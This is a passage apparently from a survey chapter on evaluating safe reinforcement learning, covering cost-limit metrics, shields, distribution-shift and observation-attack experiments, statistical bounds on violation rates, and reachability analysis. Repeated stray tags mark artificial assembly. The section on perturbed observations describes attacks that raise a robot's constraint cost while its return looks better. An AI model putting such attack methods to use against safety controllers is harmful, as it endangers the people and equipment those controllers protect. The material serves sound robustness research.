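*SteinGate* (2026) counts violating episodes instead of unsafe steps. Its "tail feasibility" is the share of episodes within the cost limit during the last 20% of training, so the word "tail" refers to the end of the run and not to the most extreme costs. Its "feasible return" is the average return of the episodes that met the limit. The results for Goal with the Point robot, at level 1 and with a limit of 25, come from six runs per method:

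| Method | Tail feasibility | Feasible return | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.258 | 19.21 | 5.0 |
| Saute | 0.563 | 14.26 | 8.0 |
| Simmer | 0.858 | 12.33 | 10.6 |
| SteinGate | 0.987 | 9.77 | 9.6 |
| EVO | 0.988 | 3.68 | 3.6 |

Saute and Simmer add the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, and EVO fits a statistical model to the largest costs. SteinGate and EVO were about equally reliable, but SteinGate earned more than two and a half times the return, so it ranks first of the five under a priority ordering. Ranking by feasible return alone would put CPO first, because that measure leaves out the 74% of CPO's episodes that broke the limit. The last column roughly corresponds to the safe reward from the previous section, with a limit of 25 instead of zero. It puts Simmer first, even though about one in seven of Simmer's late episodes exceeded the limit.

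SteinGate is reliable because it switches between improving reward and reducing cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm divides every episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. It then compares the batch with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, which specifies how many episodes should have no cost, how many may reach the limit and how the rest should be spread. If the batch is close enough to the reference, the next update aims to increase reward. Otherwise it aims only to reduce cost. The paper describes this as strict lexicographic priority. Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, SteinGate never mixes the two objectives in one update.

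The cap removes information about severity, since an episode with 26 unsafe steps and one with 1,000 both count as 1. This is deliberate, because the paper treats breaking the limit as more important than the size of the excess. Rare disasters are also easy to miss in a small batch. The paper reports that in a robustness test, the algorithm kept enforcing the limit with 8, 16 or 32 episodes per update. But if an agent behaved like Policy B, a batch of 8 would include one of its disasters only 15% of the time, and a batch of 32 about 48% of the time. The remaining batches would show no episode over the limit, so the switch would stay on reward.

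Tail feasibility covers only the last 2,000 or so of the 10,000 episodes in each run. It describes well how training settles down, and a value of 0.987 means that about 26 of these episodes still exceeded the limit. The first 8 million steps don't affect it, so an agent could break the limit in every episode up to that point and still score 1.

### The first violation

If a single mistake can destroy the robot or injure someone, the first one matters more than any average. An evaluator can measure the time to first violation, which is the number of steps an agent takes before its first unsafe one. Agents that learn from scratch do badly on this measure. If every step carried an independent 2.5% chance of being unsafe, the first violation would come at step 40 on average, so an agent that exactly met the Safety Gym threshold would almost certainly fail within its first episode. Real violations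 come in clusters, which makes the time to first violation longer, but the result still depends mostly on where the robot starts and how it moves before it has learned anything. Runs without a violation provide only a minimum time, but they need to be included because leaving them out would penalise the safest methods.

To avoid even the first mistake, an agent needs some knowledge of the danger before it starts. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supplies this knowledge as a fixed rule that marks each action in each situation as allowed or forbidden. A learner proposes actions in pursuit of reward, and when the rule forbids one, a guardian substitutes the nearest allowed action. The robot carries out only the substitute, and the learner's record of its experience contains only that action.

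As long as the rule is correct and always leaves some action available, the violation count stays at zero from the first step and the time to first violation is unbounded. Neither figure then measures the learner's priorities, because a learner that proposed only forbidden actions would have the same perfect record. In the algorithm as printed, the learner's policy update contains no separate penalty for such proposals. The method's main published result measures only success at video games. Cai and colleagues report a normalised mean score of 3.02, 45% above earlier methods of the same type, on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with a budget of 100,000 steps. To learn about priorities, an evaluator could count how often the guardian had to step in and check whether it did so less often as training went on.

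### Ignorance or a wrong priority

Without such a rule, an agent has to learn what is dangerous, and a high violation count may show only that it hadn't learned yet. Ray and colleagues make this point about model-free agents, which learn from experience without building a model of their surroundings. If such an agent also stores no past experience, it must *continually* meet unsafe events to learn about them. Once its policy becomes safe, its recent episodes contain no violations, so it has no new data from which to learn to avoid the hazards. Updates that increase reward can then move it back towards them until it has another violation. An agent that stores its experience can keep learning from an old mistake, and one with a model of its surroundings may be able to predict a mistake without making it. Ray and colleagues therefore consider both approaches especially promising for reducing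 violations in training.

The timing of violations provides some evidence about their cause. Suppose two robots each have 50,000 unsafe steps in 10 million, and so the same cost rate of 0.005. The first robot had all its violations in the first million steps, as we would expect if it needed to learn where the danger was. The second had 5,000 in every million. It may be trading safety for reward, repeatedly forgetting what it learned, or following its instructions exactly, since 5 unsafe steps per episode are well within a limit of 25.

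Many constrained algorithms, including CPO, already estimate how much cost each action will lead to, and an evaluator could log that estimate just before every unsafe step. If the estimate was low, the agent didn't expect the hazard, so the violation is weak evidence about its priorities. A high estimate makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but the agent may still have picked the action at random to explore, so the evaluator should also check what probability the policy gave that action. The clearest evidence of a wrong priority would be an agent trained with a cost limit of zero that often chose, with high probability, actions it expected to be unsafe when it had a safe alternative.

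## Tests under conditions the agent was not trained on

The benchmark scores and violation counts in the previous two sections come from agents working in the same kinds of conditions they trained in. A cost limit applies to an average over those conditions:

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{e} p_{\text{train}}(e)\, C(\pi, e)$$

Here $e$ is one set of conditions, such as a floor layout, $p_{\text{train}}(e)$ is how often it comes up in training, and $C(\pi, e)$ is the policy's expected cost there. Suppose that 90% of the training layouts have wide gaps between hazards, where the robot averages 10 unsafe steps per episode, and the other 10% have narrow gaps, where it averages 110. Its overall average of 20 is within the limit of 25. The same policy would average 110 in a building where every gap is narrow, even though training included such gaps. If a condition never came up in training, $p_{\text{train}}(e)$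 is zero and the limit doesn't restrict the cost there.

Good training can leave very little room for such changes. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. They prove that when tempting policies exist, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost exactly at the limit. If its expected cost were lower, the agent could follow a tempting policy in a small share of episodes and earn more reward without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps, a perfectly trained agent would therefore average exactly 25, and any change that adds cost would break the constraint.

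### Layout, dynamics, observations, task and rule

"Distribution shift" covers several changes that test different things:

| What changes | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Layout | Hazards are closer together than in any training episode |
| Dynamics | The floor is slippery, so the robot takes longer to stop |
| Observations | A sensor reports every hazard 10 cm farther away than it is |
| Task | The robot has to push a box instead of driving to a goal |
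| Safety rule | Touching a vase now counts as unsafe |

When a sensor fails, the correct behaviour stays the same, but the robot lacks the information to carry it out. A new safety rule changes the correct behaviour, so breaking it should not count as a failure for a fixed policy that was never given the rule. In that case, it is more useful to measure how quickly the agent learns the rule.

Safety Gym draws its training and test layouts from the same random generator, so the test layouts do not show how an agent behaves under conditions it was not trained on. If a generator always leaves at least half a metre between hazards, for example, an evaluator will never test a narrower gap, however many layouts they draw.

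### The transfer problems from Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues suggested two experiments on distribution shift. One, described in the first section, changes the task but keeps the safety requirements. The other is meant to change only the safety requirements, by moving an agent from level 1 of a task to level 2, to see how quickly it adapts. But level 2 also has more obstacles, so a higher cost could come from crowding as well as from the new requirements. A cleaner test would keep the layouts the same and start penalising contact with vases.

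Few researchers seem to have tried changing the safety requirements. The closest experiment is in *GAS* (2026), which describes a method that learns from recorded data and can follow different cost limits without retraining. The paper reports that the method stayed within the limit across the whole range tested, while an older method, CDT, exceeded tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. The experiment changes the cost limit but not which events count as unsafe.

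More research has looked at changing the task. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained agents to recognise danger in one set of tasks, then used what the agents had learned to restrict their actions in new ones. The researchers report substantially fewer incidents, such as a walking robot falling or a robotic hand dropping an object. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) adapts a technique for reusing old policies so that it works in CMDPs.

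The experiment closest to the original proposal is in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021). In Safety Gym, the robot detects the goal and the correct button with the same sensors, so a policy trained to drive to goals could already press buttons, and the task would hardly change. Grbic and Risi therefore separated the sensors before training a Point robot on Goal and moving it to Button and Push. They compared an agent trained from scratch, an agent pre-trained on Goal, and a new policy with an "instinct", a separately trained network that can override the policy near hazards.

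In Button, the pre-trained agent had far fewer collisions than the one that started from scratch, which means much of its hazard avoidance carried over. In Push, where the robot has to cross a dense grid of hazards, the pre-trained agent had large spikes in collisions. Grbic and Risi attribute these to random exploration with nothing to keep the robot out of the hazards, so the spikes are not clear evidence that the agent forgot what it had learned. The agent with the instinct did best on both tasks. In Button it had a median of 608 collisions per training run, or about one per 100,000 steps. None of these agents had a cost limit, and each collision reduced the reward by a fixed amount, so the experiment shows whether a skill transfers rather than whether a priority ordering does.

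*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transferred CPO agents from the Button task to the Goal task. Agents that kept both their policy and a learned representation of danger, and continued to refine that representation, satisfied the constraint better than agents that kept only their policy. If the experiment used the original shared sensors, though, the two tasks differed less than they appear to.

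Later studies look at forgetting directly. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that CPO agents forgot more than agents trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the parts of a network that mattered for earlier tasks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) recorded a spike in CPO's violations when the task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button. Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a safety cost, had no such spike but earned less reward. The paper suggests that CPO had forgotten the constraint, but the new task may instead have involved dangers the agent had never met. Retesting the agent on the faucet task would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had forgotten the constraint should now violate it there too.

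### The diabetes study

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) keeps the task the same, unlike the robot experiments, and changes the patient. Its simulated agent recommends insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes, who may or may not accept the recommendations. These patients need to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little insulin leaves it high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The agent receives glucose readings, the amount of insulin still active and a record of meals, but not the traits that make patients respond differently, such as their sensitivity to insulin.

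Kwon and colleagues studied eight constrained algorithms across three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the nine combinations of condition and age, they trained every algorithm on a single patient, then tested the policies, with no further training, on nine patients not used in training. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays within the target range, and the risk index measures the danger from very low and very high readings.

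| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
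| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements with the training patient but neither with the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, hardly changed because it was already failing with the training patient.

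Kwon and colleagues trained the agent on one patient to reflect how scarce patient data can be, which makes this a severe test. Training on a more varied group of patients would probably reduce the drop. They also lengthened the episodes from one day in training to seven in testing. If the figures for the training patient come from one-day episodes, some of the drop may be due to the longer run.

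The results are weak evidence about whether the agents changed their priorities. According to a check in the paper, time in range rises with the agent's reward and the risk index rises with its cost, so both objectives got worse together. That looks more like a failure to predict how unfamiliar patients respond than a decision to give up safety for reward. But both measures come from the same glucose readings, so one can't easily improve while the other declines. A better test of priorities would need an objective that conflicts with safe glucose levels.

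### What a shield adds

Kwon and colleagues also tested the policies with a shield. It takes the insulin doses the policy is most likely to recommend, combines each with every available meal size, and predicts the glucose levels that would follow. It then lowers the probability of any combination that it expects to push glucose too low or too high. If glucose is already below 60, it orders carbohydrates and blocks insulin. The table gives the gain in time in range, in percentage points:

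| Condition | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Average of all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with a pump | 4.70 | 8.05 | 4.5 |
| Type 2 with a pump | 13.54 | 14.15 | 7.8 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 5.17 | 4.46 | 4.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 13–14% for strong algorithms such as these two, but this holds only for type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, the text reports an average gain of 6.08 points, which is close to the average without the two algorithms whose time in range fell slightly. Without a pump, the shield also made glucose levels more variable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian.

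The shield leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so the gain is not evidence about the agent's own priorities. The same is true of the clean record under the guardian in the previous section. The combined result still depends partly on the agent, because the shield mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy proposes. PCPO proposed poor actions and gained less than three points in every condition. An evaluator needs the unshielded score to judge the agent's priorities, while the shielded score is relevant to deciding whether to use the whole system.

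### Hidden changes in dynamics

Robots also have properties that their sensors may not measure, such as mass and friction. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained Point and Car robots on four tasks with a cost limit of zero. For each training episode, they drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from between 0.3 and 1.7. In the tests, they drew the values from outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5.

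One method estimates the current dynamics from the robot's recent movements. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand, and refits the weights as new data arrive, without retraining the policy. When the robot is close to danger, a shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each, allowing a safety margin for prediction error. It then picks an action that is still predicted to be safe, or the least dangerous one if none is. The method also penalises risky actions during training.

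Under the new conditions, the full method combined high returns with low cost rates across the four tasks. CPO and Saute also kept their cost rates low but gave up return. An agent that respects a priority ordering should sacrifice the lower objective when it can't meet both, but these two algorithms had already sacrificed return on several tasks during training, so their low cost rates may reflect how little they did. Most of the other algorithms varied widely, even though all six comparison algorithms received the true hidden values as inputs and the full method had to infer them.

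The tests also added obstacles while changing the dynamics. If a robot hits more hazards on a slippery, more crowded floor, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The useful evidence about the policy itself comes from a version trained with the penalty but tested without the shield. This version also performed well, though less consistently than the full method. The published trigger rates, between 7% and 29%, can't replace this test because the shield triggers whenever the robot is close enough to danger to need a full check, even if the action it proposed was safe.

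### Perturbed observations

Liu and colleagues leave the robot and its surroundings alone and corrupt only what it observes. They took trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with almost no violations and kept the network weights fixed. An attacker then altered each observation slightly, up to a maximum size $\epsilon$, which they increased in steps. One attacker picked the alterations that would lead to the highest cost, and another those that would lead to the highest *reward*. The table gives results for the reward attack:

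| Task | Return, no attack | Cost, no attack | Return, attacked | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.16 | 625 | 184 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 |

In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast but must keep to a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. Under attack, the car's return rose by 11% while its constraint cost went from almost zero to 184. Someone monitoring only the return would have thought the car was doing better. Return rose on four of the six tasks in the study, and constraint cost rose on all six.

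The attack shows how much the agent's compliance depends on accurate information. It isn't evidence that the agent values reward over safety. A driver who tries to obey the speed limit will still break it if the speedometer reads too low. A designer may care about this dependence just as much as about the agent's priorities.

The results also depend on which attack is used. An older attack, designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, chooses alterations that change the agent's actions as much as possible. It lowered the return but often failed to raise the cost, because a robot whose actions are disrupted may stay away from the danger. On Car-Circle it raised cost less than random noise did. An evaluator who used only this attack could wrongly conclude that the constraint was secure.

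Liu and colleagues then trained agents on attacked observations. On Car-Run, their agent trained against the cost attack had a cost of only 0.02 under the reward attack. This training reduced return without an attack by about 10% on Car-Run and about 40% on Car-Circle. They used the same maximum size of alteration in training and testing, so the agents faced disturbances no larger than those they had trained on. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that attacks on observations can still compromise safe controllers, even when the attacker has no access to the policy.

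### Does risk grow in proportion to the shift?

Evaluators can't test every possible change, so it would help to have a rule that predicts the risk from the size of a change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the bound

$$\mathbb{P}(v_t = 1) \le \alpha + L\,\delta_t$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, $\delta_t$ is the size of the change and $L$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 2% and $L$ is 0.1, a change of size 0.3 raises the maximum probability to 5%, and a change of 0.6 raises it to 8%.

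The paper gives only a sketch of the proof, which assumes that the environment's dynamics and the safety cost are both Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in conditions can alter them only by a proportionally small amount. A hazard with a sharp edge violates this assumption. Suppose a robot always passes exactly 5 cm from a hazard, and someone moves the hazard towards the robot's path. After a 4.9 cm move the robot never touches the hazard, but after a 5.1 cm move it touches it every time. The probability of contact jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound the change.

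An $L$ of 20 per metre still works from this starting point, because the bound reaches 1 just as the hazard reaches the robot. But if the robot passes 1 mm from the hazard, $L$ must be 1,000 per metre. Agents that maximise return have a reason to take the shortest route and pass close to hazards, so $L$ may have to be very large for the agents that most need testing.

Random variation in the robot's path makes the
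probability of contact change more gradually as the hazard moves. If the robot's position varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the probability rises by at most about 20 percentage points for each centimetre the hazard moves. With a standard deviation of 1 mm, it can rise by about 40 points per millimetre. More precise robots therefore need a larger constant. Small changes in dynamics can also change the outcome abruptly. For example, a car that stops just short of a wall on a dry road may hit it on a slightly wetter one.

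Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for altered observations, but they require the policy to be smooth instead of the safety cost. A designer has more control over the policy than over the safety cost, but the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and alterations of up to 0.05, as on Car-Run, it rules out nothing unless the policy is so smooth that changing the observation by a full unit shifts the action probabilities by no more than about 5%.

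Tomashevskiy tested a method that forecasts changes and restricts the agent's actions when a change looks too large for the agent to adapt to in time. In a simulated motorway merge, the method reduced the share of steps with violations from 6.9% to 4.4% over the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic. But the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 further changes. The result therefore describes driving in constantly changing traffic rather than recovery from one change. A further test varied how often the traffic changed but not the size of the changes, so it doesn't test the bound. The paper also doesn't fully report task performance, so the car may have avoided violations by making less progress.

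### Changing one condition at a time

A sound test keeps the policy fixed, changes one condition in increments, and records return and cost at each level. Liu and colleagues come close to this by testing five trained policies, for 50 episodes each, under gradually larger alterations. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, also recommends looking beyond training conditions, and measures constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer.

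In the invented example below, the floor becomes more slippery, and each cell gives return and then cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Friction, compared with training | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20, 15 | 20, 15 | 20, 15 |
| 80% | 14, 15 | 20, 24 | 16, 22 |
| 60% | 8, 17 | 19, 48 | 9, 41 |
| 40% | 3, 22 | 18, 95 | 2, 88 |

The agents behave identically under training conditions. As friction falls, Agent D gives up return and stays within the cost limit, as a priority ordering requires. Agent E keeps almost all of its return while its cost rises far above the limit. Agent F gets worse on both return and cost, which suggests it can no longer control the robot well.

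These patterns still need checking. Agent D may earn little return because driving on a slippery floor is hard, rather than because it is being careful. Running it on an equally slippery floor without hazards would show how much it could earn there. Agent E may have the wrong priorities, or it may not have detected the change in friction. If its own cost estimates stayed low while it drove into hazards, the second explanation is more likely. It may also have learned to avoid something that coincided with the hazards only in training, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation.

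Staying within the limit of 25 unsafe steps may be impossible at 40% friction. The evaluator can check this by training a new agent at that level. If the new agent stays within the limit, the limit was attainable and the old agents failed to meet it. If it doesn't, the limit may be impossible to meet there or training may have failed, and the evaluator can't tell which from this test.

Cost can rise abruptly, so an evaluator should test in smaller steps around the point where it starts to rise. Agent E passes at 80% friction and fails at 60%, but the table doesn't show where in between it crosses the limit. After testing each change separately, the evaluator can combine them. A robot may cope with a slippery floor by braking early and with a poor sensor by keeping its distance, but on a slippery floor with a poor sensor it may notice the hazard too late to brake.

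## Statistical bounds and formal proofs

A robot that completes every test episode without a violation may still have a true violation rate above zero. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on that rate, and formal methods can sometimes prove that it is zero under stated assumptions.

### What a clean record rules out

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains at least one violation. If episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

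$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A robot whose true rate is above the limit would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the robot's rate is below the limit also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

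| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Thirty episodes is a realistic number, since Eckel and colleagues tested three policies per algorithm for ten episodes each. Even if all 30 episodes had been clean, the true violation rate could still have been 9.5%. Policy B from the first section, which spends 2% of its episodes stuck in a hazard, would complete 30 episodes without a violation 55% of the time.

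Thirty clean episodes don't even establish that the average cost is within 25. A bad episode can contain up to 1,000 unsafe steps, so a violation rate of 9.5% is compatible with an average cost of 95. Without further assumptions about how many unsafe steps bad episodes contain, an evaluator needs 119 clean episodes to bring the upper limit on average cost below 25. One violation among the 30 episodes would raise the upper limit on the violation rate from 9.5% to 14.9%.

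For a limit of one in a million, the robot would have to drive for 3 billion steps without a violation, which is 300 times as long as the Point robot's training run in Safety Gym.

### Seeds and episodes

A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, so three seeds produce three different policies. Ten clean episodes from each are weaker evidence about any one policy than 30 clean episodes from that policy would be. The 9.5% limit still holds for the average violation rate of the three policies, but one of them could have a rate of 25.9% if the other two never fail.

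From more test episodes, the evaluator learns more about these three policies but little about the training method. Even if unlimited testing showed all three policies to be perfectly safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of seeds that produce an unsafe policy would be $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, treating each seed as an independent trial. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 seeds, all producing safe policies.

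Whether the number of episodes or the number of seeds matters more depends on the claim. A company that will install one trained policy in all its robots should test that policy for as many episodes as it can. Researchers who recommend a training algorithm to others need many seeds. Published comparisons mostly make claims about algorithms, often with three to five seeds.

### The same arithmetic for cars

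*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to automated vehicles. Drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

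That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the same death rate to within 20%, evaluators would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. A safer vehicle would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates.

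The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the roads change. If the company updates its software in the sixth year, the earlier miles are evidence about a different policy. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, acknowledges that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on overconfidence, since a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones. The post recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had from other precautions. This can reduce the number of miles needed, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the earlier evidence.

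### Searching for failures

Random testing mostly covers easy conditions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. The final agents failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so the researchers used records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker. This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations.

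They tested the approach on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The search draws a large batch of starting conditions, 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

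| Task | Random testing | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Training the humanoid took slightly under 300,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 300,000 more episodes of random testing would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no failure from the median agent. The ranges are also relevant to the question of seeds, since the least reliable of the five driving agents failed more than 13 times as often as the most reliable.

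Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Reliability didn't improve steadily, so the last version wasn't necessarily the best. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had no recorded failures, so the evaluator could only have picked one of them at random. Targeted testing selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

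Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, distinguish three goals: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The results in the table concern the first. For the third, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky conditions more often than they occur and then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate:

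$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is how often condition $x_i$ normally occurs, $Q(x_i)$ is how often the evaluator tests it, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed. Suppose narrow gaps make up 1% of normal layouts and 50% of the tests. Each failure in a narrow gap then counts as 0.02 of a failure. If the robot fails in 100 of 1,000 tests, all in narrow gaps, its estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

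For the car, this method needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, while random testing needed 510,000. However, Uesato and colleagues could only confirm these figures by measuring the true rates with up to 20 million random episodes.

### Newer searches, and a commercial truck

Recent work applies similar searches to systems that fail much less often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial automated truck in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the test adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, while a simple academic driving model crashed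 in 40% of its episodes.

Adaptive stress testing, which trains a second agent to choose harmful errors, produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, produced nine collisions in 300 episodes. Neither figure is a crash rate, because the searches chose the errors. The 2,000 collision-free episodes still put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the crash rate under the assumed errors, and the collisions the searches found are compatible with that bound.

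These collisions are poor evidence that the truck's planner, which selects paths using a hierarchy of rules, puts those rules in the wrong order. In four of the nine collisions found by the second method, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, but the planner was acting on a false position for the other vehicle. The size of the position errors was also an assumption, meant to represent the worst sensor that a specification would accept, and nobody has checked whether the same errors cause collisions on a road.

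Other researchers use the predictions to improve the agent. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) collect extra training data in scenarios where their network predicts failure, and report 59–67% fewer failures in walking and object-handling tasks. They point out that the network's score ranks scenarios by risk but is not a calibrated probability. Low scores in every scenario therefore do not bound the failure rate. Retraining also produces a new policy, which has to be tested again.

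Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend importance sampling to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability.

### Why an empty search is not a bound

The 3/n rule requires test conditions drawn at random from the conditions the agent will meet. A search breaks this requirement by design. Suppose the robot fails whenever a hazard lies directly behind its starting position, which happens in 1% of normal layouts. A search for narrow gaps might try such a layout only once in 100,000 tests, so after 1,000 tests it would almost certainly have found no failures. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true failure rate is 1%.

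Reweighting is correct on average but doesn't help much here. In the rare batch that includes the neglected layout, the single failure gets a weight of 1,000 and the estimate is far too high. In nearly every other batch, the estimate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that importance sampling can miss failures that the modified model used for testing rarely produces. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where adaptive methods can easily overlook the third and get a biased estimate.

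Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show how to get a valid bound from a targeted search. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the test conditions from the suspected danger area and the rest from normal conditions. No failure can then have a weight above $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is at most

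$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the weighted failure rate in $N$ tests and $\hat{V}$ is its sample variance. If the tests find no failures, the first two terms are zero. With half the tests aimed at the danger area and 95% confidence, a limit of one in a thousand then takes about 17,200 tests, nearly six times as many as plain random testing. The method pays off when failures exist and the search finds them consistently, because their small weights keep the variance low. For an agent that never fails, searching makes the bound worse.

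### Reachability analysis

Formal methods replace sampling with proof. In an invented example, a robot is $x$ metres from a hazard straight ahead. Its controller, a neural network with a single neuron, moves it $\max(0,\ 0.5x - 0.5)$ metres forward at each step.

Reachability analysis follows a range of positions at once. Suppose the robot starts 2 to 3 metres from the hazard. The neuron then outputs a move of between 0.5 and 1 metre towards it. Subtracting the largest move from the nearest start, and the smallest move from the farthest start, gives a new range of 1 to 2.5 metres. The analysis repeats the calculation from this new range. If no range includes the hazard, the robot is safe from every starting position between 2 and 3 metres, for as many steps as the analysis covered.

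The second range is 0.25 to 2.5 metres, and the third extends past the hazard, to −0.5, so the analysis can't prove the robot safe, even though the real robot never gets closer than 1 metre. The calculation combined the nearest position with the largest move, but the controller makes its largest move only from the farthest position. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. Practical tools track how the move depends on the position, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation, especially with large networks and long episodes.

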